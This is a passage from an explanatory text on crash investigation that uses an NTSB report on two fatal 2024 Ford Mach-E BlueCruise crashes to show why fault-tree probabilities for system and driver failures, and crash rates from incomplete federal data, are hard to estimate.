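Eight years after Tempe, investigators still could not count on having the records they needed. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E drove into a stationary car at night. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed. Drivers may take both hands off the wheel while using it, but they have to watch the road.

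The recorded speeds were 74.7 mph in San Antonio and 72.4 mph in Philadelphia, and neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact. For San Antonio, the investigators had information about where the driver looked in the last five seconds, but one set of data that Ford received from the car ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. For Philadelphia, they had forward-camera images taken one second apart, and the car travelled 32 metres between images. These images can show what was on the road, but they are too far apart for replaying software that tracks objects continuously.

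In the author's reconstruction, the top event is "the car hits a stationary vehicle without braking". An AND gate joins "the automatic systems do not brake" (A) and "the driver does not respond" (D). The NTSB found that the cars' collision avoidance systems likely could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. The probability of A in these conditions is therefore probably near 1, although two crashes are too few to derive an exact figure. An average over all situations in which such systems should brake, including slow daytime traffic, would be far too low. An investigator who used that average might look for a broken sensor when the conditions were simply beyond what the system could handle.

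Speed is part of the conditions too. The Philadelphia driver was travelling about 27 mph over the 45 mph limit in a work zone. The NTSB concluded that at the limit, the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe. A failure rate for highway speeds applies to this crash, but a lower rate might have applied if BlueCruise had prevented her from speeding.

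D is even harder to quantify. In the San Antonio crash, the car's infotainment system distracted the driver. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB cited alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. Ford's driver monitoring did not reliably prevent such distraction, because a brief glance at the road reset its warning timer. It also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The absence of a warning is therefore not evidence that a driver was paying attention.

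The investigators also could not take a crash rate for BlueCruise from the federal statistics. Manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report, and Ford's data transmissions did not include direct signs of a crash, such as the release of an airbag. The NTSB considers the federal data on such crashes likely incomplete. If half the crashes are missing, the calculated rate is half the true rate, even if the distance driven is known exactly. The two fatal crashes happened eight days apart, and a rate calculated for those eight days would be far too high.

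The NTSB called for requirements to record crash data and notify others of crashes automatically. It also called for better driver monitoring and limits on speeding with BlueCruise. Recording would take little storage on the campus shuttle, because at five images per second the last minute before a crash is only 300 images.
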